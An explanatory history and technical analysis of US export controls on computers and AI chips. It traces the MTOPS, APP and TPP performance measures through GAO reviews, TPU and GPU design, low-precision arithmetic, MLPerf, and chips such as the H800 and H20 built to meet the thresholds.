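The 1996 limits relied heavily on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. The study concluded that American computers rated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already available worldwide and impossible to control, and that the same would be true of computers rated at 7,000 MTOPS by 1997. Many US national security programs ran on computers rated at about 7,000 MTOPS or at 10,000 and above, so a limit of 7,000 might still protect something of value.

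They argued that tracking computers below 7,000 MTOPS would cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. They listed six things that make a computer harder to control: its power, how easily the owner can upgrade it, its size, the number sold, whether it is sold through dealers, and the price of the cheapest version. About two years after a model goes on sale, customers start to replace it, and the manufacturer may no longer know where the old machines are.

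GAO found little evidence behind these conclusions. The researchers hadn't estimated the cost of tracking, and their estimates of how many sales would make it difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. They also hadn't assessed how countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes, although this was part of their assignment. The study's principal author said that the government didn't collect the necessary data. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when the researchers had said that controls below 4,000 were already futile.

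GAO also concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, and Japan, Germany and Britain also had export controls. Computers built in China and India were thought to reach about 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS, and one official said that Russia had never built one faster than 2,000.

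The Commerce Department replied that "foreign availability" was a Cold War concept that made little sense in global markets, and that computing power was of secondary importance for many military projects. GAO asked for the research behind the claim about military projects and received none beyond the Stanford study. The Defense Department said the study had been only one of many sources. GAO reviewed the four sources that officials named and found that the study was the only one they cited consistently.

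The two sides were partly answering different questions. GAO asked whether China could buy an equivalent computer from a supplier outside the United States, while the Stanford researchers asked whether the United States could keep track of its own computers after selling thousands of them. A lack of foreign suppliers doesn't refute the Stanford argument. But GAO was right that a claim about excessive cost needs a cost estimate. Without one, the Stanford study gave little reason to prefer 7,000 MTOPS to 5,000 or 10,000.

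### Clusters

The limit applied to individual computers, so buyers could get around it by connecting smaller ones in a cluster. GAO reported in December 2000 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. Twenty processors of 3,500 MTOPS each add up to the same total, and none would have needed a licence.

The technical barriers to clustering computers were low. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that clustering added only 10% to 30% to the cost of the computers. The system software was widely available, and universities around the world taught the programming. GAO pictured one cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

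Still, a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS was less capable than a purpose-built machine with the same rating. Computers in a cluster spend time handing out tasks and exchanging results, which MTOPS ratings don't take into account. The Livermore analysts estimated that commercial clusters reached at most about a third of the performance of the best parallel computers. Clusters also took a lot of manual work to operate, and some problems can't be divided into parts that run side by side. But GAO had good grounds to conclude that the controls couldn't keep high performance computing from countries of concern, because a slower or less convenient machine could do much of the same work.

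GAO also reported broad agreement that MTOPS was a poor measure even of a single computer. The rating depended very heavily on clock speed and took no account of how fast data moved to and from memory. In December 1997 a meeting of officials, manufacturers and academics had found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. The participants still considered MTOPS adequate for a single computing element, but advised a review every two years. By 2000 experts wanted to replace it, and every alternative they discussed had problems of its own:

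| Alternative | Objection that GAO recorded |
|---|---|
| Count the processors | Experts don't agree on what a processor is, and some are much faster than others |
| Measure power use per MTOPS, relative to the size of the box | Two equally fast computers in different boxes get different results |
| Use the LINPACK benchmark | The result changes with the operating system, and designers could work around any fixed test |
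| Tie the limit to the sales of new processors | The data may be unreliable, and sales say nothing about national security |
| Control network equipment instead | Manufacturers around the world sell it cheaply |

A Commerce Department advisory committee had studied the first three, and none of them dealt with clusters. GAO recommended that the department convene a panel of experts to look for something better. The Energy Department agreed. Commerce and Defense accepted most of what GAO said about clusters and MTOPS but argued that a panel was unnecessary because the government was already reviewing the matter. GAO asked for documents showing this, but neither department supplied any.

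### The increase to 190,000 MTOPS

In January 2002 President Bush raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The justification was that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that when auditors contacted the ten companies named in the report to Congress, only Unisys was making such a server by May. Some of the others planned to follow in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to, because there was little software or demand for such powerful servers. A market research firm found that no company had shipped any in the first quarter of 2002.

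The forecast came from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase. Commerce officials told GAO that they hadn't done a formal study of foreign suppliers because the industry had made its case informally. The potential sales were also small. In 2001 the department received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved all but one.

The report to Congress, like those in earlier years, also said little about military uses. In August 2000 the administration had discussed 22 military applications, although a study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. In 2002 Defense officials said it might be impossible to compile a full list. GAO calculated from their data that computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the department's computing needs, so it was unclear what the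 limit still protected.

The State Department conceded that the report had gaps but defended its main conclusion, that high performance computers were no longer controllable. It argued that clusters could match the controlled machines in the vast majority of uses, and that the American weapons laboratories were also moving towards clusters. GAO replied that clusters were still slower and took more effort, and that the higher limit would let foreign militaries avoid those drawbacks by buying a finished machine. It cited an October 2001 Defense Department analysis that found clusters didn't match stand-alone systems. Defense Department officials disagreed among themselves on this point.

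GAO showed that the administration hadn't done the analysis the law required and that its forecast was wrong. But those findings didn't make the old limit effective, and the State Department turned out to be right about where the technology was heading. By November 2005, according to a later Commerce Department letter, 360 of the 500 fastest listed supercomputers were clusters.

Abandoning MTOPS was also legally difficult because the 1998 act stated its limit in that unit. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending computer export controls, but he kept them because the act required them. That December, the European Union proposed dropping the MTOPS limit from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries then coordinated export controls. The United States declined, partly because its law required MTOPS. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against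 repealing the provisions.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

In 2004 the Commerce Department convened a panel, which chose a new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The Wassenaar countries adopted it in December 2005. McLoughlin and Fergusson wrote in January 2006 that the change might need approval from Congress because the act referred to MTOPS. President Bush sent Congress a report on 3 February, and the new rule took effect on 24 April.

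APP is much simpler than CTP. For each processor, the exporter calculates:

APP = 64-bit operations per cycle × clock speed × weight

The operations are additions and multiplications of numbers with at least 64 bits. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all other processors. The exporter adds up the results for all the processors, with no discount for additional ones, and states the total in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The new licence limit for tier 3 countries was 0.75 WT.

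The weights come from tests of how much of its peak performance each machine achieved. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls 0.3 "a rough approximation" based on a range of applications. In examples from its guide to the formula, one Cray X1E processor does about 3.5 times as many operations per second at peak as one AMD Opteron core, but its weighted rating is more than ten times as high, at 0.0163 WT compared with 0.00156. A computer could therefore have 480 Opteron cores without reaching the limit, but only 46 Cray processors.

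The invented 1 GHz chip does two 64-bit operations per cycle, or 0.002 trillion per second, so its APP is 0.002 × 0.3 = 0.0006 WT. The table gives the ratings of the 32-chip server with shared memory under both formulas, along with two variations:

| Server with 32 chips | CTP (MTOPS) | Share of old limit | APP (WT) | Share of new limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chips | 48,250 | 25% | 0.0192 | 2.6% |
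| Chips with the added 32-bit mode | 64,333 | 34% | 0.0192 | 2.6% |
| Vector processors with the same 64-bit speed | 48,250 | 25% | 0.0576 | 7.7% |

APP fixed two problems with CTP. Short-number modes no longer raise the rating, as the second row shows. The third row shows that CTP gave the same rating to a vector machine and an ordinary one, although officials considered vector machines far more important for national security. APP rates the vector machine three times as high as the ordinary one.

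The table also shows that the new limit was much looser. Without a licence, an exporter could put up to 126 of the original chips in a shared-memory computer under the old rules and 1,250 under the new ones. For the vector version, the number rose less, from 126 to 416. The bureau predicted that licence applications would fall by about 90%, although this meant only six fewer over six months. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that only one of the 29 computers the department had licensed since the 2002 increase would still have needed a licence.

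There is no fixed conversion rate between MTOPS and WT. To convert the lower limits elsewhere in the regulations, officials looked for a chip whose CTP matched the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, became 0.00001 WT. A higher limit in MTOPS didn't always become a higher limit in WT. One limit of 12,000 MTOPS became 0.003 WT, while another of 28,000 MTOPS became 0.002 WT. Officials set the main limit of 0.75 WT separately, based on what they thought other countries could already build and what they thought they could still control.

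GAO couldn't determine how the agencies had arrived at 0.75. They had collected a large amount of data but hadn't recorded how they used it to choose that figure, or why they had rejected others. They had relied on the TOP500 list, whose entries come from the machines' owners and manufacturers. The Commerce Department answered that entrants had to submit LINPACK results, that the list's organizers checked some at random, and that the ratings agreed with the Defense Department's own tests of comparable systems. Commerce didn't document how many systems the agencies had compared. The Defense Department said that a complete list of military uses was impractical. Its working group had instead examined 94 systems that the US government used for military and nuclear research.

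Choosing those 94 systems was a sensible way to identify the most important computers, and random checks make it unlikely that the TOP500 list was badly wrong. But neither reply explains why the limit was 0.75 rather than, say, 0.5 or 1. GAO did not assess whether APP was the best replacement for MTOPS.

APP did little about clusters. Servers on an ordinary network still counted separately, so a cluster of them stayed outside the limit, even though most of the world's fastest computers at the time were clusters. The Defense Department accepted this, writing that export controls could only restrict access to "the most efficient and reliable computers" and couldn't stop an adversary from doing military work on other computers.

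The new formula also did not measure memory bandwidth or the speed of connections between processors, except through the two weights. The bureau says officials had considered measuring these directly since 1999, but every proposal had problems of definition or needed more confidential data from manufacturers. Using only two weights creates a sharp boundary. To count as a vector processor, a chip needs at least two vector units and eight vector registers (small stores for rows of numbers), each holding at least 64 numbers. A chip with seven such registers has a weight of 0.3, and an eighth would triple its rating without adding arithmetic speed.

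A fixed limit in WT was also bound to go out of date, as the limits in MTOPS had. By June 2006 the Commerce Department had already approved licences for two more computers above 0.75 WT, and it expected applications to rise again as manufacturers put more cores on each chip. APP counted only 64-bit arithmetic, so a processor that could not do it had an APP of zero, however fast it was with shorter numbers. This became a serious gap once AI developers turned to low-precision chips.

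## GPUs, TPUs and low-precision arithmetic, 2006 to 2026

In November 2006, about half a year after the Adjusted Peak Performance export rating took effect, Nvidia launched the GeForce 8800 GTX, a graphics card for video games. Its GPU had 128 arithmetic units, each performing two operations per cycle at 1.35 GHz, for a peak of about 346 billion FLOP/s. Nvidia also released CUDA, a set of tools for writing non-graphics programs for GPUs. The card worked in 32-bit numbers and had no circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, so its export rating was zero.

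Much scientific computing needs 64-bit numbers, so a rating of zero was defensible at first. A neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. It mostly doesn't need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors rarely change the answer. Engineers could therefore fill a chip with small, imprecise arithmetic circuits. Such chips have very high peak figures, but these are hard to compare with a CPU's because the two kinds of chip perform different operations and are slowed down by different things.

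### Google's first TPU

In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition would require it to double its data centres. Its engineers designed, built and installed a specialised chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 15 months, and Google began using it in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes this first TPU, which could only run models that were already trained (inference) and calculated with 8-bit whole numbers.

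The core of the chip is a grid of 256 by 256 multiply-accumulate units. The chip loads a block of weights into the grid, one per unit. Input numbers then enter from the left and move across the grid. Each unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the product to a running total and passes the total to its neighbour. Because numbers move directly between neighbours, the chip accesses memory far less often. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip's area.

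The peak is 65,536 units × 2 operations per cycle × 700 million cycles per second, or about 92 trillion operations per second. The grid can reach that rate only when the weights and inputs are both 8-bit. It runs at half speed if either is 16-bit, and at a quarter, or 23 trillion operations per second, if both are.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell server CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU from the same data centres. They ran six neural networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work, and weighted the average by how much Google used each kind:

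| Chip | Clock (MHz) | Peak (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (billion bytes per second) | Measured speed (CPU = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haswell CPU | 2,300 | 1.3, floating-point | 51 | 1 |
| K80 GPU (one of two chips on the card) | 560 | 2.8, floating-point | 160 | 1.9 |
| TPU | 700 | 92, 8-bit whole numbers | 34 | 29.2 |

The TPU's clock was less than a third as fast as the CPU's, yet the TPU did the work 29 times as fast. From the peak figures, one would have expected it to be 71 times as fast. On individual networks, the TPU was 1.2 to 71 times as fast as the CPU. The geometric mean, which SPEC uses, was only 14.5 times as fast.

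Even the K80's peak was open to dispute. The full card peaked at 8.7 trillion FLOP/s with both chips in a "boost" mode that raised the clock to as much as 875 MHz. Google turned boost off because the extra power and cooling would have forced it to put fewer cards in each server. One chip at its normal clock peaked at 2.8 trillion FLOP/s.

The choice of precision favoured the TPU. The researchers had an 8-bit CPU version of only one network. It ran about 3.5 times as fast as the floating-point version, and they left it out of the comparison. If all six networks had sped up as much on the CPU, the TPU's average lead would have fallen from 29 times to about 8 times. But rewriting software for 8-bit arithmetic on a CPU took a lot of work, so the floating-point results may fairly represent what Google's CPUs were doing at the time.

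Response deadlines also affected the chips' relative speed. The developers of one network required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. Chips are most efficient when they process requests in large batches, but this makes users wait longer. With the deadline, the CPU reached 42% of its maximum throughput on this network and the TPU reached 80%. The TPU was 41 times as fast as the CPU; without the deadline, it would have been about 21 times as fast.

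### Memory bandwidth and the roofline model

The TPU had 71 times the CPU's peak but only two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline* (2009), introduced the roofline model, which shows how such an imbalance limits a chip's speed. In the model, a job can run no faster than the lower of the chip's peak and the chip's memory bandwidth multiplied by the job's operations per byte. On a graph, this limit rises with operations per byte, then flattens at the peak, like a roof. It flattens at the ridge point, which is the number of operations per byte a job needs before the chip can reach its peak. Jouppi and colleagues put the ridge point at 13 for the CPU, 9 for the GPU and 1,350 for the TPU.

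A multiply-accumulate is one operation in those three figures but two in the same study's peak of 92 trillion, so the limits in this table include a factor of two. For the first network, the limit is 34 billion bytes per second × 200 × 2, or 13.6 trillion operations per second.

| Network | Multiply-accumulates per byte of weights | Roofline limit (trillion operations per second) | Measured | Share of peak |
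|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 13% |
| MLP1 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 11% |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4% |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 3% |
| CNN0 | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 | 93% |
| CNN1 | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 | 15% |

MLPs are the simplest kind of neural network, LSTMs handle sequences such as speech, and CNNs mostly handle images. MLPs and LSTMs made up about 90% of the TPUs' work, but limited memory bandwidth kept the four MLP and LSTM applications at or below 13% of the chip's peak speed.

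The roofline model can overestimate performance, as it does for CNN1. CNN1 averages enough operations per byte to reach the peak, but four of its layers do only 32 operations per byte, so the grid sits idle while their weights load. Other layers are too small to fill the grid, so about half of its units do no useful work even when it is active.

The researchers also simulated changes to the design. Raising the clock speed by 50% made almost no difference to average speed. Giving the TPU the same type of memory as the K80 made it about three times as fast. A grid of 512 by 512 units, which would have quadrupled the peak speed, made the chip slightly slower. For example, one of the networks uses a matrix of 600 by 600 numbers. The original grid covers it in nine steps of 2 microseconds, for a total of 18 microseconds. The larger grid takes four steps of 8 microseconds, for a total of 32, and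 much of the grid is unused.

### Training and text generation

Google's eighth generation of TPUs comes in two versions. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, list these specifications:

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Training | Running finished models |
| Peak at 4 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | 12,600 | 10,100 |
| Memory bandwidth (billion bytes per second) | 6,528 | 8,601 |
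| Ridge point (operations per byte) | about 1,930 | about 1,170 |

The last row divides peak performance by bandwidth. The 8t's peak performance is 25% higher, but whether it is faster in practice depends on the job.

In training, the chip applies each weight to thousands of tokens at once, so it does many operations for every byte it reads. At, say, 3,000 operations per byte, both chips are above their ridge points and can reach their peak speeds, so the 8t keeps its 25% lead.

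Text generation is different because the model produces one token at a time and has to go through its weights again for each one. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and needs one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 4 operations per byte. If the chip serves 50 users together, it can use each weight 50 times per reading, which makes 200. (This ignores the data that the chip stores about each conversation.)

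| Job | TPU 8t limit (trillion FLOP/s) | TPU 8i limit (trillion FLOP/s) | Faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 3,000 operations per byte | 12,600 | 10,100 | 8t by 25% |
| Text generation for 50 users, 200 per byte | 1,306 | 1,720 | 8i by 32% |
| Text generation for one user, 4 per byte | 26 | 34 | 8i by 32% |

The two chips perform equally at about 1,550 operations per byte. With a single user, each runs at less than 0.5% of its peak.

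Vahdat explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google deliberately gave the 8t more computing throughput for training and the 8i more memory bandwidth for work where users are waiting, though both chips can do either job. The roofline comparison probably understates the 8i's advantage, since that chip also has three times as much fast on-chip memory and a network with shorter paths between chips.

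A tax on peak performance would charge more for an 8t than for an 8i, even if both were used only to generate text. A tax on memory bandwidth would instead charge more for the 8i, even if both were used only for training.

### Tensor cores and shorter numbers

GPU designers adopted the same idea as the TPU on a smaller scale. In 2017 Nvidia released the V100, its first GPU with tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. Each of its 640 tensor cores multiplies two 4 by 4 blocks of 16-bit numbers per cycle and adds the result to a third block, which takes 64 multiply-accumulates. The chip also has 5,120 ordinary units for 32-bit arithmetic. At 1.53 GHz, the peaks are:

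- Tensor cores, 16-bit: 640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion = about 125 trillion FLOP/s
- Ordinary units, 32-bit: 5,120 × 2 × 1.53 billion = about 15.7 trillion FLOP/s

At 64 bits the peak is about 7.8 trillion operations per second, a sixteenth of the tensor-core peak. Programs that don't multiply matrices get no benefit from the tensor cores, so the peak that applies depends on the software as well as the chip.

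Jouppi and colleagues cite estimates that multiplying 8-bit whole numbers takes a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. In 2017 developers still did nearly all training in floating-point arithmetic and used 8-bit whole numbers only for inference. Nvidia added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic with the H100 in 2022 and a 4-bit version with its next generation, Blackwell. By June 2026, AMD had a method for training language models with 4-bit numbers (AMD 2026).

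A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so these formats attach a shared scaling factor to each small block of numbers. AMD's format, MXFP4, adds one 8-bit factor for every 32 numbers, and Nvidia's NVFP4 adds one for every 16. Each number therefore takes up 4.25 bits in MXFP4 and 4.5 bits in NVFP4. A law that refers to "bit length" would have to specify whether the scaling factor counts.

On many chips, halving the number of bits does not double the speed. Google Cloud's *TPU v4* lists 275 trillion operations per second at both 16 and 8 bits. On Nvidia's Rubin GPU, going from 16-bit to 8-bit floating-point numbers raises the peak more than fourfold. Total Processing Performance, the export measure for AI chips, nevertheless converts between precisions by simple multiplication, which is accurate only when halving the bits doubles the speed.

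A chip's speed can differ between floating-point and whole numbers even when both use the same number of bits. A specification table for Nvidia's Rubin, published by Wccftech, lists 17,500 trillion operations per second for 8-bit floating-point numbers and only 250 trillion for 8-bit whole numbers. Nvidia had evidently decided that AI developers no longer needed much whole-number arithmetic. A limit based on 8-bit whole-number operations would have made sense for the first TPU, but it would underrate Rubin by a factor of 70.

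### Sparse figures and current data sheets

Advertised peaks can also include operations that the chip never performs. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can skip half the multiplications if two out of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Nvidia therefore advertised both a "dense" 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s and a "sparse" peak of 624 trillion. To get the extra speed, a developer has to set half the weights to zero in this pattern and usually retrain the model to recover its accuracy. Only the dense figure applies to models without this pattern.

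Mixing sparse and dense figures distorts comparisons between chips. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) compares Rubin's 50,000 trillion FLOP/s at 4 bits with Blackwell's 10,000 trillion and concludes that Rubin is five times as fast at inference. But NVIDIA labels the Rubin figure as sparse, while the Blackwell figure is dense. NVIDIA's dense figure for Rubin is 35,000 trillion, which is 3.5 times Blackwell's.

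The next table compares Rubin with Google's Ironwood TPU and Intel's Xeon 6980P, a 128-core server CPU from 2024. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* gives a total for 9,216 Ironwood chips that works out to about 4,600 trillion FLOP/s per chip at 8 bits. The 16-bit figure is half that. The CPU figures come from the peak formula, using a 2 GHz clock and, for each core per cycle, 32 operations at 64 bits, 64 at 32 bits, 1,024 at 16 bits and 2,048 at 8 bits.

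| Precision | Rubin GPU | Ironwood TPU | Xeon 6980P CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 33 | – | 8.2 |
| 32-bit | 130 | – | 16 |
| 16-bit | 4,000 | 2,300 | 262 |
| 8-bit | 17,500 | 4,600 | 524 (whole numbers) |
| 4-bit, dense | 35,000 | – | – |
| 4-bit, sparse | 50,000 | – | – |

*Peak performance in trillions of operations per second. A dash means that the chip lacks the mode or that the maker advertises no figure for it.*

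Rubin is 4 times as fast as the CPU at 64 bits and 33 times as fast at 8 bits. It is 1.7 times as fast as Ironwood at 16 bits and 3.8 times as fast at 8 bits. A regulator who wanted a single conversion rate between these chips would first have to choose a precision, and developers keep moving to lower ones.

Some cells have more than one possible value. Nvidia also lists 2,000 trillion FLOP/s for Rubin in a mode that accepts 32-bit numbers but shortens them before multiplying, which is about 15 times the strict 32-bit figure. The Xeon figures use its base clock of 2 GHz. Using Intel's maximum of 3.9 GHz would nearly double the whole column, although the chip couldn't keep all its cores at that speed. The Xeon's jump between 32 and 16 bits comes from a small matrix unit in each core, so the distinction between a CPU and an AI chip is less clear than it was in 2015.

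### MLPerf

The obvious alternative to unreliable peak figures was to time chips on real AI work. Jouppi and colleagues warned against simply counting the inputs a chip processed per second, because the count mostly reflected the size of the network. Their TPU could process 360,000 inputs per second with one network and 4,700 with another. They called for a suite of standard networks that engineers could run on many kinds of chip.

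A group of companies and universities launched MLPerf, a benchmark suite with separate tests for training and inference, in 2018. *MLPerf Training*, a page from MLCommons, the consortium that runs the suite, describes the training score as the time a system takes to train a model to a target quality. The target prevents entrants from gaining speed by training a worse model. If 4-bit arithmetic makes each training step twice as fast but the model needs 20% more steps to reach the target, the benchmark records a training time that is 60% of the original, not 50%.

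Training starts from random numbers, so running times vary. Entrants repeat each run several times, and the score is the average without the fastest and slowest runs. In the "closed" division, everyone trains the same model in an equivalent way and can adjust only certain settings, but entrants still choose their own software, numerical precision and number of chips. The "open" division also permits other models and methods.

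NVIDIA (2026) reports that in the November 2026 round, Rubin GPUs were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the same number of GB300s, the previous generation, depending on the model. Rubin's dense 4-bit peak is 35,000 trillion FLOP/s, 2.3 times the GB300's peak of about 15,000 trillion. The peaks therefore moderately overstated Rubin's advantage on all seven tasks. Rubin's software was also newer and may improve.

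MLPerf results are better evidence than a data sheet of how fast a system trains a particular model. They would be difficult to use in a law, partly because entry is voluntary and most combinations of chip and task have no result. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that only Nvidia's platform had results on every training task in November 2026. Google (2026) published ten results, some on Ironwood TPUs and some on Nvidia GPUs. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) reports that Intel's Xeon was the only CPU entered on its own in the September inference round.

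The tests also measure whole systems, covering models, software and hardware together, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025). In June 2026, Nvidia trained the DeepSeek-V3 model to the target in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s. In November, 1,024 GB300s took 8.03 minutes. Eight times as many chips were only four times as fast, so each chip in the larger system appears to have done half as much useful work per minute. Newer software may explain part of the difference, but software gains are also a problem for a legal rating, because they could push a chip over a legal limit months after its sale. HardverFokusz.hu reports that software alone made some of Nvidia's inference results up to 1.6 times as fast between two rounds in 2026.

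The tasks also change quickly. By November, other tasks had replaced two of the seven training tasks in Nvidia's June results, a large Llama model and a recommendation system. MLCommons also says it sometimes modifies published results, which would be a problem if a tax bill depended on them.

The greatest difficulty is that a law would reverse the incentives. Companies now spend months tuning their software for MLPerf to show how fast their chips are. If a high score meant a licence requirement or a larger tax bill, they would want a low one, and it is easy to make a computer train slowly. An agency could test the chips itself, but it would need engineers as skilled as the manufacturer's to find out how fast they can run.

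### LINPACK in mixed precision

Low precision has also complicated the measurement of scientific computers. The LINPACK benchmark behind the TOP500 list uses 64-bit arithmetic. A newer version, now called HPL-MxP, also requires an answer with 64-bit accuracy, but lets the computer do most of the calculation with shorter numbers and then correct the result.

For example, a computer that keeps only two digits would solve 3x = 1 and get x = 0.33. A more precise check shows that 3 × 0.33 is 0.99, which is 0.01 too small. The computer corrects this by solving 3y = 0.01, again with two digits, and adding the result, 0.0033, to its first answer to get 0.3333. Each repetition adds more correct digits, and for a large set of equations the checks take far less work than the first solution.

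In November 2020 Japan's Fugaku supercomputer ran the standard LINPACK at 442 quadrillion FLOP/s and the mixed-precision version at about 2,000 quadrillion. Both scores are the same textbook number of operations divided by the running time. The machine was therefore about 4.5 times as fast when it could use shorter numbers, even though the answer had to be just as accurate.

Fugaku's mixed-precision result undermines the reasoning behind Adjusted Peak Performance, which ignores short-number arithmetic on the assumption that it contributes little to serious scientific work. The result doesn't show that Fugaku had 4.5 times as much capacity for all science, because the benchmark uses equations well suited to the correction method, and on some real problems the corrections fail to converge.

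Chip makers now use a related technique to advertise 64-bit speed. The table Wccftech published lists 200 trillion FLOP/s for 64-bit matrix multiplication on Rubin, six times the 33 trillion its 64-bit circuits can perform. Nvidia reaches the higher figure by splitting each long number into shorter pieces, multiplying the pieces in low-precision circuits and combining the results. An export rule that counts 64-bit operations would have to specify whether it includes those performed this way.

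## Export limits on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting exports of AI chips to China. Its existing measure for computers, Adjusted Peak Performance, ignores arithmetic below 64 bits, so the bureau wrote a new test for individual chips. A chip needed a licence if it met both of these conditions:

- Its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, came to 4,800 or more.
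- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

The second condition reflected how developers train large models. They spread the work over thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia's A100 only just met both conditions. Its 312 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carried exactly 600 GB/s. Within about a month Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but slower links. In 2023 it made a version of the faster H100 with slower links as well.

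| Chip | Operations × bit length | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Licence needed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No |

Slower links between chips often add little to training time. Suppose one step of a training run takes a second of arithmetic, after which the chip exchanges 90 gigabytes with its neighbours. The exchange takes 0.1 seconds on an H100 and 0.225 seconds on an H800, so the step takes 11% longer on the H800. If the software can calculate and exchange data at the same time, the difference may disappear. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip to manage communication.

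The bureau concluded that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the transfer rate from the test.

### Total Processing Performance and performance density

The 2023 rule gave the remaining measure a name, Total Processing Performance (TPP), and a more exact definition:

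TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, so a chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers and keeps the running total in 32 bits counts as an 8-bit chip. If a chip works at several precisions, the exporter calculates TPP for each and uses the highest. Only dense figures count, not the doubled "sparse" speeds on many data sheets.

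A manufacturer can't lower the rating by splitting a processor into several small ones and packaging them together. CSET explains that exporters have to add up everything on a circuit board. But chips on separate boards are counted separately, so a buyer could still order many slower ones.

The bureau wanted a lower limit for that reason, but a TPP limit of 1,600 on its own would have covered gaming cards and discontinued data-centre chips. It therefore added a second measure:

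performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic dies in square millimetres

A die is a single piece of silicon, and a logic die is one that calculates rather than stores data. Newer designs and manufacturing methods fit more arithmetic into each square millimetre, so density distinguishes recent chips from old ones. A density limit also covers smaller versions of a fast chip. A quarter of an H100, for example, would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, but the same density as the whole chip.

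The limits are in an entry of the export regulations called 3A090. For chips that a company designs or markets for data centres, they are:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full licence |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice to the bureau 25 days before shipment |
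| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to the bureau 25 days before shipment |

Other chips, such as those for gaming, need only the notice, and only if their TPP is 4,800 or more. Officials tell the two groups apart by features such as high-bandwidth connectors and by the manufacturer's advertising. Two chips with the same TPP and density can therefore face different rules.

One company or trade group complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) disagreed but said its new wording made the calculations easier. The formula is clearer, but the limits are not, because they now involve two measures, four overlapping ranges and a judgement about marketing.

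### The H20

Nvidia's data sheets list 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second for the H100 and 296 trillion for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule. Both chips have a die of about 814 square millimetres.

- H100: TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and density = 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4
- H20: TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368, and density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20's TPP was about 1% below the limit of 2,400 in 3A090.b.1, and its density was below the limit of 3.2 in 3A090.b.2, so Nvidia could export it without a licence or a notice.

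The chip's density was low because Nvidia had disabled or slowed most of the arithmetic circuits on a large die, and disabled circuits still count toward die area. At the H100's density, a die with the same arithmetic performance would have measured about 122 square millimetres, and the chip would have needed a full licence.

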